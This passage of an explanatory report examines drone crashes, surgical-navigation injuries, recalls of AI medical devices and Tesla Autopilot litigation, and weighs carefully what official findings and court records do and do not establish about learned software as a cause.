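A drone's software can catch this error without switches. It can compare each height reading with the one before, since an aircraft that was at 66 metres a tenth of a second ago cannot be on the ground now. It can also reduce the thrust slightly and check whether the drone starts to sink, which happens only in the air. Amazon may have meant checks of this kind when it said it had since added "multiple sensor inputs", a phrase quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. Kudrna declined to describe them.

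The company suspended its drone flights in January 2025, but said that the crashes were not the main reason. It had found that dust around its base near Phoenix could also cause a wrong altitude reading in very rare cases. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude sensing on 12 March, and the company resumed commercial deliveries in April.

No published evidence suggests that a learned component produced the false height. Measuring height by timing a reflection requires no machine learning, and neither does a rule that stops the motors after touchdown. Bloomberg suggested that the industry's enthusiasm for computer vision might help explain why Amazon gave up mechanical sensors, which could lead readers to see the crashes as a failure of artificial intelligence. Unless Amazon discloses otherwise, the crashes are best grouped with cases where people assume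 that learned software was involved but it was not.

### A failed test of the emergency landing

A crash two months later is more likely to have involved a learned detector. Amazon designed the MK30 to make a "safe contingent landing" when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, or when several systems fail. The drone then switches to vertical flight, and its perception system searches the ground for a clear spot.

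On 21 February 2025, Amazon tested this function at Pendleton. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but struck the cart and came to rest beside it. It then rose without a command, began to oscillate, and crashed. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

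The software evidently detected the hazard above. It may have missed the cart, misjudged the distance to it, or given the other drone priority. Each error would need a different repair, and the NTSB did not establish which one occurred, why the drone rose again, or whether the detector was machine-learned. Amazon had deliberately created the difficult situation on a closed site, where a developer should want to find such a fault.

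### The crane at Tolleson

In October 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The times below come from copies of the NTSB's records for both collisions on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent research site.

| Time, 1 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew makes its morning scan and finds no obstruction |
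| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone takes off |
| 09:49 | It hits the boom about 1.25 miles (2 km) from its base |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the boom |

The first drone's planned height was about 200 feet (61 metres). The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet and that the impacts occurred at 150 to 165 feet. These heights are approximate, but they leave no safe margin between the route and the boom. The first drone's battery came out and caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, although police told reporters that paramedics had checked one person for possible smoke inhalation, according to Newsio's *Amazon faces FAA NTSB probe after two delivery drones crashed into crane* (2025).

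Amazon's crews normally scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The morning scan was probably accurate when they made it, but it was out of date half an hour later. If two scans are five hours apart, an obstacle that goes up at a random moment between them stands unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. The crane had been up for about two hours when the first drone arrived. This was a failure of validation, in the sense used earlier, because the procedure, even when followed perfectly, did not allow for a crane that builders can put up in 30 minutes.

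A rule that closes a route as soon as a drone on it stops transmitting could have prevented the second collision by keeping the second drone on the ground, even if the drones had no ability to recognise cranes. The first drone reached the crane about two minutes after takeoff. If the second flew the same route at the same speed, it took off around 09:56, about seven minutes after the first had crashed.

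Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona the day after the collisions and planned to restart them the next day, having finished its own review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The review found no fault in the system, and Amazon introduced extra visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association disagreed, telling the FAA that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

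Both could be right, if Amazon meant that everything on board worked as designed. The MK30 is supposed to respond to obstacles, yet neither drone avoided a large stationary crane in daylight, with visibility of 10 miles. The detector may have missed the boom, which was partly an open lattice and so harder to detect than a wall, or the drone may not check for fixed obstacles while cruising, or it may have detected the boom too late to turn. The NTSB has not released what the perception system recorded, and by August 2026 it had not given a probable cause, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether a learned detector played a part at Tolleson.

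Another MK30 cut an internet cable in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025 as it climbed away from a customer's garden. This time the emergency landing worked. The drone damaged its propellers but hurt nobody, and Amazon itself reported the event and paid for the repair.

### A drone show with no learned component

Drones can fail in much the same ways without any learned software. On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 small drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water. Each drone followed a fixed list of timed positions, as little as 1.5 metres from its neighbours, and had no sensors for avoiding them.

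*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2025) attributes the drones' control problems and ditching to wind. The manufacturer's wind limit was 15.6 knots (8 metres per second). The crew's last readings before launch, taken at ground level, were 12 to 14 knots. The pilot remarked that nobody had measured the gusts at the height of the show, but launched anyway. Over the harbour, the drones met wind of more than twice the limit. Since the force of wind grows with the square of its speed, it pushed them more than four times as hard as wind at the limit would have.

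The ground computer displayed the wind speed at the drones, but the pilot did not know that it did, and the software had no alert for wind above the limit. The operator also had no procedure for checking that its pilots knew the software's functions.

A second warning came within 45 seconds of the first take-off, when the computer flagged 123 drones, about a quarter of the total, as out of position. One second later, the swarm set off automatically towards the show area. About half a minute after that, the pilot tried to make the drones hold their position but had not selected any, so the command failed. A second command got through five seconds later, but drones were already colliding. When the computer lost contact with nearly 400 of them, some were hovering, some were trying to return, and others were landing where they were, over water.

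A simple software check could have kept the swarm above the launch site, for example by preventing it from moving off while more than ten drones were out of position. The operator has since added several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue, and sends up single drones to measure the wind before a show. The ATSB asked the manufacturer to add a wind alert, and the manufacturer said it was considering one.

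At both Docklands and Tolleson, people checked a condition before the flight, and the drones kept flying when it changed or differed along the route. Investigators could trace the whole Docklands failure without interpreting a trained network. They had the computer's screen recording and the pilot's account, and could compare both with a published wind limit.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most widely repeated claim about a drone with learned software comes from a war and concerns the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, which can circle over an area before diving at a target and exploding. An operator can fly it manually, and STM says it can also attack autonomously using artificial intelligence.

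The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described a 2020 offensive by the UN-recognised government against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". It named the Kargu-2 as an example of such systems and also mentioned other types of loitering munition. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operators.

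These sentences do not establish that a Kargu-2 chose and attacked a person by itself. The "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks, and "remotely engaged" could mean that operators controlled them. The remark about programming may describe how soldiers had set up the drones that day, or only what the Kargu-2 can do. The passage gives no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 attack. The panel was documenting illegal arms transfers, so it only needed to show that the drone was in Libya. It listed the transfer under 27 May 2020 and named Turkey as responsible.

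The claim grew as journalists and researchers retold the passage. According to *Deadly drones act alone*, New Scientist first drew attention to the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, then wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) first stated as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added "if confirmed" in the next sentence. Other outlets were more careful. The radio station WRVO (2021) pointed out that the panel had not explicitly said the weapons killed anyone.

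Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* relayed Kallenborn's view that the phrase "significant casualties" in the panel's text strongly implied that the autonomous weapons had killed people. But the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which were losing to a combination of autonomous weapons and larger unmanned aircraft. Crews may well have died with their vehicles, but the panel did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2.

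James Vincent questioned the story within days, in a Verge article of 3 June 2021 that is reproduced in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook. Kallenborn himself said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the weapon had attacked people autonomously, and that it would be hard to find out. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argued that programming a mission is itself a form of human control and that the drones were "probably not quite killer robots". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the event as *Incident 121* and marks the harm to soldiers as alleged.

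This case also belongs under "alleged." Even proof that the drone attacked autonomously would not show that a learned component failed. If the drone struck the kind of target its operators had chosen, it worked as they intended, however objectionable the attack. It would have failed if it hit something they had not meant it to hit, and the panel's passage describes no such error.

### Why official findings are scarce

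The NTSB bases its effort on an event partly on severity, and a drone crash with no injuries ranks low. It classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. It did not travel to the scene of the failed emergency landing, and Amazon supplied the statement that the drone had no mechanical failure or malfunction. Investigators have released nothing for the MK30 comparable to the camera and radar record they published after the Ford crash in Philadelphia. In Libya, an attack would probably have destroyed the drone that carried it out, along with any record on board.

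None of the official findings on these drone cases identifies a learned component as a cause. That is weak evidence that such components are safe, because investigators have not published what the learned detector detected in the two cases where it might have mattered most, the failed emergency landing and the crane collisions.

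## Surgical robots and AI-guided surgery: injuries without an established cause

Independent agencies investigated most of the drone crashes, though they published little about the software. Injuries during surgery are rarely investigated independently. A hospital or manufacturer sends the FDA an adverse event report, which is often the only public record. Claims that artificial intelligence has injured surgical patients rest mainly on these reports and on lawsuits that were still undecided in February 2026.

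### Who moves the instrument

News stories about robotic or AI surgery often mix up three kinds of machine.

| Machine | What it does | Who moves the instrument | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon-controlled robot | Copies the surgeon's hand movements inside the body | The surgeon, from a console | Not needed for the movement |
| Navigation system | Shows where the instrument is on a scan of the patient | The surgeon, by hand | In some newer systems, to interpret the scan |
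| Autonomous robot | Cuts or stitches by itself | The software | Common in recent research |

The best-known surgeon-controlled robot is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. Engineers can write the conversion of hand movements into smaller instrument movements as ordinary geometry.

Surgeons act on what a navigation system displays, even though the system itself moves nothing. If the display is wrong, a skilled surgeon may cut in the wrong place, just as the controller in the stop-sign example stops the car in the wrong place when it receives the wrong position. One navigation system with a learned component is Smith+Nephew's TESSA, for keyhole surgery on joints. It uses AI to build a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy from a scan and lays the model over live video, according to *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026).

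Robots that operate on soft tissue by themselves are still mostly experimental, although some bone-surgery robots cut along a path the surgeon has approved. None of the cases below involves an autonomous robot.

### Fourteen years of reports on surgical robots

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues searched more than 2.9 million records in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse event reports, for the names of surgical robots and their makers. Much of each record is free text, so they wrote a program to extract the type of operation, the harm and the fault, and reviewed its results by hand. They found 10,624 events reported between 2000 and 2013, when American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The events included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. A 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*,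 still describes these as the most comprehensive data of their kind.

The table shows the types of failure. Some reports describe more than one and appear in several rows.

| Failure | Reports | Filed as injuries | Filed as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or a damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
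| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 |
| Other, such as damaged cables | 5,092 | 55 | 1 |

The category "unintended operation" includes instruments that the system failed to recognise and instruments that did not work at all, as well as movements that the surgeon had not commanded.

Only five of the 144 death reports described a malfunction. The researchers read the 86 death reports filed before 2013 and found that half attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's history and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 27 gave no usable cause. Malfunctions were far more common in the injury reports, appearing in 254 of the 410 from the same years.

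This is good evidence that surgical robots break, but not evidence about machine learning. The study identifies no learned component in any of the robots, and most of the faults it describes are mechanical or electrical. The only machine learning it mentions is in the software that the researchers used to analyse the reports. In a later study of robots for hip replacement, *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (2024), Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues counted 546 problems reported between 2017 and 2021, of which more than half (304) were hardware failures during the operation. Citing such figures as failures of artificial intelligence assumes a learned component that the reports do not show.

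The system errors bear more directly on verification because the robot's own runtime monitors detect them. When the robot detects a fault it cannot correct, it stops, and the team has to restart it or finish without it. In 62 per cent of these reports, the surgeon switched to a non-robotic technique. Stopping is therefore a minimal risk condition only if the team can take over. In one chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot shut down permanently. The surgeon chose to hold the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation became very long, the gas inflating the patient's body cavity escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blamed inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures.

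### What TruDi shows the surgeon

TruDi is a navigation system for operations on the sinuses, which lie close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries. The patient has a CT or MRI scan before the operation, and the software aligns it with the patient's head when the operation starts. The system then tracks the tip of the instrument using a magnetic sensor inside it, and shows the tip's position on the scan.

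In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi, which it had sold for about three years, would use machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, found that the FDA had received reports of at least 10 injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. In most of the reports, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

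According to Acclarent, the learned component identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. If that description is complete, magnetic tracking locates the instrument on the scan, so an error in the instrument's position would more likely come from the tracking or the alignment of the scan than from the learned component.

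But surgeons might describe either error in the same words. If the software draws the carotid artery 3 millimetres from its true position, the instrument tip can appear in the right place on the scan and still look clear of an artery it is about to touch.

TruDi could show the wrong position even without machine learning. According to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction*, Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments in March 2019 because faulty calibration made the system display the tip's orientation incorrectly. A second recall, in September 2023, covered a curette (a scraping instrument) used with software version 2.3.1. The system displayed the curette's tip in the wrong position, which could lead to a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull, according to a notice from the California Department of Public Health. This recall came after the announcement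 about machine learning, but the stated reason does not mention it.

### Two strokes and an inconclusive court record

In June 2022, a surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, used TruDi while inflating a small balloon in Erin Ralph's sinus to widen its opening. Ralph alleges in her lawsuit that the system "misled and misdirected" him and that he injured a carotid artery. She had a stroke, and doctors removed part of her skull to make room for the swelling. In May 2023, one of Donna Fernihough's carotid arteries was damaged while the same surgeon was performing the same kind of operation on her. She had a stroke that day and also sued. The 2023 recall does not obviously explain either injury, because it concerned a curette and both operations used a balloon.

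Before suing Acclarent, Ralph asked a court to let her question the company under oath to find out what had caused her injury. She wanted to know whether the surgeon had been negligent, a specialist monitoring her nerves had made a mistake, or the TruDi navigation system was defective, particularly because of its use of artificial intelligence. A trial judge agreed, but a Texas appeals court told the judge to withdraw the order on 7 June 2024 (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). The appeals court held that Ralph had not shown why she needed the testimony before filing a suit, and it did not decide whether TruDi was defective.

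Her lawyer told the trial court that the evidence so far was inconclusive. The monitoring company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working, and the surgeon's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A display could have misled him, or he could have misjudged his position for some other reason. Reuters could not check the records because a court order protects them.

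The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014. Fernihough alleges in a lawsuit that the surgeon warned the company about unresolved problems before it added machine learning, but Reuters could not confirm this. Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology.

The meaning of that number depends on what the company measured. If the software finds the carotid artery in only four patients out of five, the number is dangerously low. It could also mean that the software's outline of the artery overlaps the true outline by 80 per cent. If the artery is 5 millimetres wide and the outline is the right size, the outline is then about 0.8 millimetres out of place. A surgeon could allow for that error by keeping a margin around the artery.

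Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". This is a fair description of what such reports can establish. Integra also said there was no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury. This defence is weaker, because the companies would hold much of the evidence that could settle the matter, such as software records and sales figures.

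### From 8 reports to at least 100

Before Acclarent added machine learning, the FDA had received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Tom's Hardware presented this rise in its headline as the result of adding AI. The number of reports, however, is the product of four quantities:

reports = n × p × s × d

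Here n is the number of operations, p is the probability of a problem in each operation, s is the share of problems that somebody reports, and d is the average number of reports per reported problem. Only p measures how safe the system is in use. The invented figures below keep p constant.

| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 3 | 4 | × 1.33 |
| Operations per year | 5,000 | 15,000 | × 3 |
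| Share of problems reported | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | × 2 |
| Reports per reported problem | 1 | 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of a problem | 1 in 312 | 1 in 312 | None |

Together these changes multiply the number of reports by 12, from 8 to 96, although the system is exactly as safe as before.

Most of the real values are unknown. The later period is longer, about four years compared with three. The companies have not published how many operations used TruDi in either period, but use of a product usually grows in its first years on the market.

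Reporting habits can also change a great deal. Between 2006 and 2013, the annual number of reports about surgical robots rose about 32-fold, while the number of operations rose 10-fold. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the rate of injuries and deaths stayed fairly constant from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. They suggest that the extra reports came partly from a 2012 change in how the manufacturer reported broken instruments, and partly from publicity after the FDA and the press raised concerns in early 2013. The 2023 recall and the lawsuits could similarly have increased the number of reports about TruDi.

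Such changes could be large, because most problems are never reported to the FDA. Hospitals that published their own figures found malfunctions in an average of 3 per cent of robotic operations, whereas the rate in the FDA's database was 0.46 per cent. If those hospitals were typical, the agency received reports of roughly one malfunction in six.

The number of reports may differ greatly from the number of failures. The FDA warns that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and that reports often lack detail. Reports can also be wrong. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and told Reuters that the device had missed only one, and that some of the others involved problems displaying data. However, Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion and declined to explain each case fully.

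Injuries are a better basis for comparison than malfunctions, because manufacturers must report serious injuries and are less likely to overlook them. The FDA received one report of an injury in about three years before the change and at least 10 in about four years after it. If surgeons used TruDi equally often each year in both periods, and the risk and reporting stayed the same, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. If they used it twice as often each year in the later period, the probability is about 15 per cent, which is too high to rule out chance.

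The same uncertainty means that nobody can use the figures to rule out a problem with TruDi. The rise is a good reason to investigate, because if TruDi's use hardly grew and reporting habits stayed the same, problems became about nine times as frequent.

Even a proven increase in p would not show that the learned component caused it. Other things changed at about the same time, including the instruments. In August 2020, for example, the FDA cleared the curette that Acclarent later recalled. Surgeons may also have used TruDi without its machine-learning features, and a report that only names the system would not show whether they did.

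### What data would settle it

The obvious remedy is to count operations and injuries for each software version, but serious injuries are so rare that this would take a very long time. Suppose the true risk is one injury in 10,000 operations, and researchers want to know whether a new version has doubled it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need approximately

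n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²

operations with each version. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, that is about 235,000. Malfunctions are more frequent and would need fewer operations, but only if hospitals recorded all of them in the same way.

Records from individual operations would be more informative. To find out what went wrong in one, an investigator would need:

- the software version and a log of which features the surgeon used
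- the original scan, and the software's labels and suggested path
- the recorded position of the instrument tip, and a measure of how well the scan matched the patient's head
- a scan taken afterwards that shows where the injury is

With these records, the investigator could tell the possible errors apart. If the logged position of the tip differs from the site of the injury, the tracking or the alignment was probably wrong. If the logged position matches the injury but the software drew the artery elsewhere, the learned component made an error. If the tip position and the drawn artery were both correct, the cause probably lay outside the navigation system. Crash investigators did a similar analysis with the Uber car's recorded labels, but nobody has published such a record for a TruDi operation.

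The learned component also needs a separate test. Independent specialists could outline the arteries and bone on scans from several hundred patients and compare their outlines with the software's. The patients would have to include people with unusual anatomy, severe disease or earlier sinus surgery. The specialists could then estimate how often the software makes dangerous errors without waiting for anyone to be hurt, but the test would not show whether such an error caused Ralph's or Fernihough's stroke.

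### Recalls of devices with AI

TruDi is one of many devices under scrutiny. The FDA's list of authorised medical devices with AI has 1,357 entries, and Reuters found at least 1,401 adverse event reports about them from 2021 to October 2025. Only about 115 of those reports mention software, algorithms or programming.

Recalls are firmer evidence than adverse event reports, because a recall means a company has acted on a fault. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI-enabled medical devices against the FDA's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3 per cent, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these events, and delayed or lost functions for another 44.

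The total of 182 overstates the number of separate faults. The researchers counted every combination of a device and a recall number, so one fault could appear several times.

About 43 per cent of the recall events came within a year of the device's clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as roughly double the rate for all devices cleared in the same way. The comparison covers only the first 12 months, so it does not show that companies recall AI devices twice as often overall. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

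Lee and colleagues also grouped the devices by whether they had reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or on existing patient data. After they adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. This suggests companies could find more faults before a product goes on sale.

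A later study found weaker support for that conclusion. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, and companies had recalled 43 of them. The raw recall rates were similar to the earlier result, at 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for those with one. But after adjusting for other features, the researchers estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one. The margins of uncertainty were wide and overlapped almost completely.

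Much of the raw gap may therefore reflect differences between the devices. Companies had recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with hardware, but 2.1 per cent of purely software products. Hardware can break, overheat or leak, and a scanner recalled for an electrical fault counts as an AI recall even if its learned component works correctly. Neither study identifies how many recalls resulted from an error by a learned component.

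### What clearance by similarity tests

Most medical devices with AI reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. Broadly, this means that the new device has the same purpose and that any technical differences raise no new questions about safety. The manufacturer does not have to test the device on patients before clearance.

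TruDi reached the market through this route. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, an earlier product in the same line used the CARTO ENT Navigation System as its predicate. In January 2020, before Acclarent announced TruDi's machine learning, the FDA (2020) cleared a version of TruDi based on non-clinical tests.

Such tests suit magnetic tracking quite well, because the accuracy specification is clear and engineers can check it directly. They place the instrument at a known point and measure the distance between that point and the position the system reports. For one TruDi probe, the average error was 0.43 millimetres, and the devices stayed within a 2-millimetre accuracy limit.

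However, it covers only the combination tested. Acclarent supported the curette's clearance with bench tests and simulated operations on cadavers. Three years later, it had to recall TruDi because the curette's tip appeared in the wrong place with a particular software version. If the curette and TruDi had worked together correctly before that version, this was a regression like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release.

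The procedure is less suited to a learned component that labels anatomy, because the component's errors depend on the patient. Testing it requires scans from many different people, and a predicate without a learned component provides no standard for such a test. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that manufacturers often satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices that had no AI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that gaps in the evidence can also pass from one device to the next, because the predicate may itself have had little clinical testing.

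A new kind of device can instead go through the De Novo procedure, in which the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. TESSA reached the market this way. But a company seeking 510(k) clearance can still do more than the minimum, and the public record includes a clinical study for 505 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues examined.

FDA scientists can also test a device's algorithms themselves. Former employees told Reuters that they used to try to "break" the models by running them in various clinical situations. Early in 2025, about 15 of the roughly 40 people in the unit that did this work left or lost their jobs. The health department says the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

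It is unclear whether anyone at the FDA reviewed TruDi's learned component. Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2022) covers software version 2.3 and dates from March 2022, after the announcement about machine learning. Yet the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the 2.3.1 update under the January 2020 clearance. Under American rules, the manufacturer decides whether a change to a cleared device is significant enough to need a new application. Acclarent may have concluded that this change did not need one, or the learned component may have had a separate clearance that the recall record does not mention.

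The FDA cleared version 3 of TruDi in July 2023 (FDA, 2023). The clearance took 28 days, according to the database entry *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, and the published clearance document doesn't mention training data. In the Ralph case, Acclarent's lawyer offered a sworn statement naming the supplier of the AI and addressing whether the FDA had approved its addition. Ralph's lawyer insisted on questioning the company instead, but the appeals court refused to allow the questioning.

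## Who or what was held responsible, and on what evidence

Nobody has published a record of what TruDi's software did during the operations that ended in strokes. Road crashes usually leave more evidence. Investigators, regulators, juries and prosecutors have reached conclusions about several of them, and these can seem to conflict when they answer different questions.

### One crash and five questions

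On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beside the road, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

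| Question | Who answers it | Test | Answer for Key Largo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the crash happen? | NTSB | The board's judgement of the evidence | None known |
| Does this model pose an unreasonable risk? | NHTSA or the maker | Patterns across many crashes and complaints | Tesla's 2023 recall covered the model, for weak controls against misuse |
| Which part of the machine behaved wrongly? | Engineers | Fit with the recorded data | Disputed |
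| Who must pay for the harm, and how much? | Civil jury | More likely than not | McGee 67 per cent at fault, Tesla 33 per cent |
| Did someone commit a crime? | Criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt | No felony conviction known |

These answers can all be true. The recall covered two million cars and did not depend on what happened in Key Largo. A jury can find a company liable on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction.

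The 33 per cent is the jury's judgement of how to divide the blame, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. If the crash required both an inattentive driver and a car that let him stay inattentive, removing either would have prevented it. An investigator can list both conditions, but a jury has to assign shares of blame that add up to 100 per cent.

### The recording that Tesla said it did not have

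The engineering question was hard to answer because the best evidence was missing for years. After the impact, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the victims' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have it. The lawyers then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything on purpose.

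The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected what was ahead but did not brake or warn McGee. If so, the failure lay in how the car responded to its detections, and a better detector would not have saved Benavides Leon. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In 2019, Autopilot was also not designed to stop for traffic lights or stop signs, so an engineer could conclude that the software had worked as specified and still object to Tesla allowing its use on that road.

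### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami set compensation at about $129 million and assigned Tesla 33 per cent of it, or $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs claimed that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. The jury could accept these claims without deciding whether any trained network had made an error.

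The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot had misled McGee about the car's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness, and on 9 November it was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No decision is known as of mid-November.

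The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court multiplied only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million and Tesla would owe roughly $170 million in total. A limit based on the full compensation would be $387 million, which is well above the punitive damages the jury awarded, so it would have no effect.

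Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an interest in the outcome, and neither argument is evidence about what happened in Key Largo.

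Many such suits end before a jury can assign responsibility. In February 2023, a Model S hit a fire engine in Contra Costa County, California, at about 113 km/h, killing its driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. The car's data showed that he had switched on Autopilot 12 minutes earlier. His family argued that the name "Autopilot" had led him to believe the car could drive itself, and the judge found it plausible that the name could mislead customers, according to Yeniçağ's *Tesla'dan otopilot davasında sürpriz karar*. Tesla blamed the driver for ignoring its warnings. Kang (2026), in *Tesla, Calif. Family Settle Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, reported in August that the two sides had agreed to settle. Tesla admitted no liability.

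### The Tempe operator and the Gardena driver

Criminal courts have dealt with two of the people who were supposed to be supervising these systems. In the Tempe case, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in March 2019. That November, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the television show on her own phone and had looked down to read work messages on another. The case did not go to trial because she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation. Since endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk, her plea did not settle how far her conduct, the software or Uber's staffing had caused the death.

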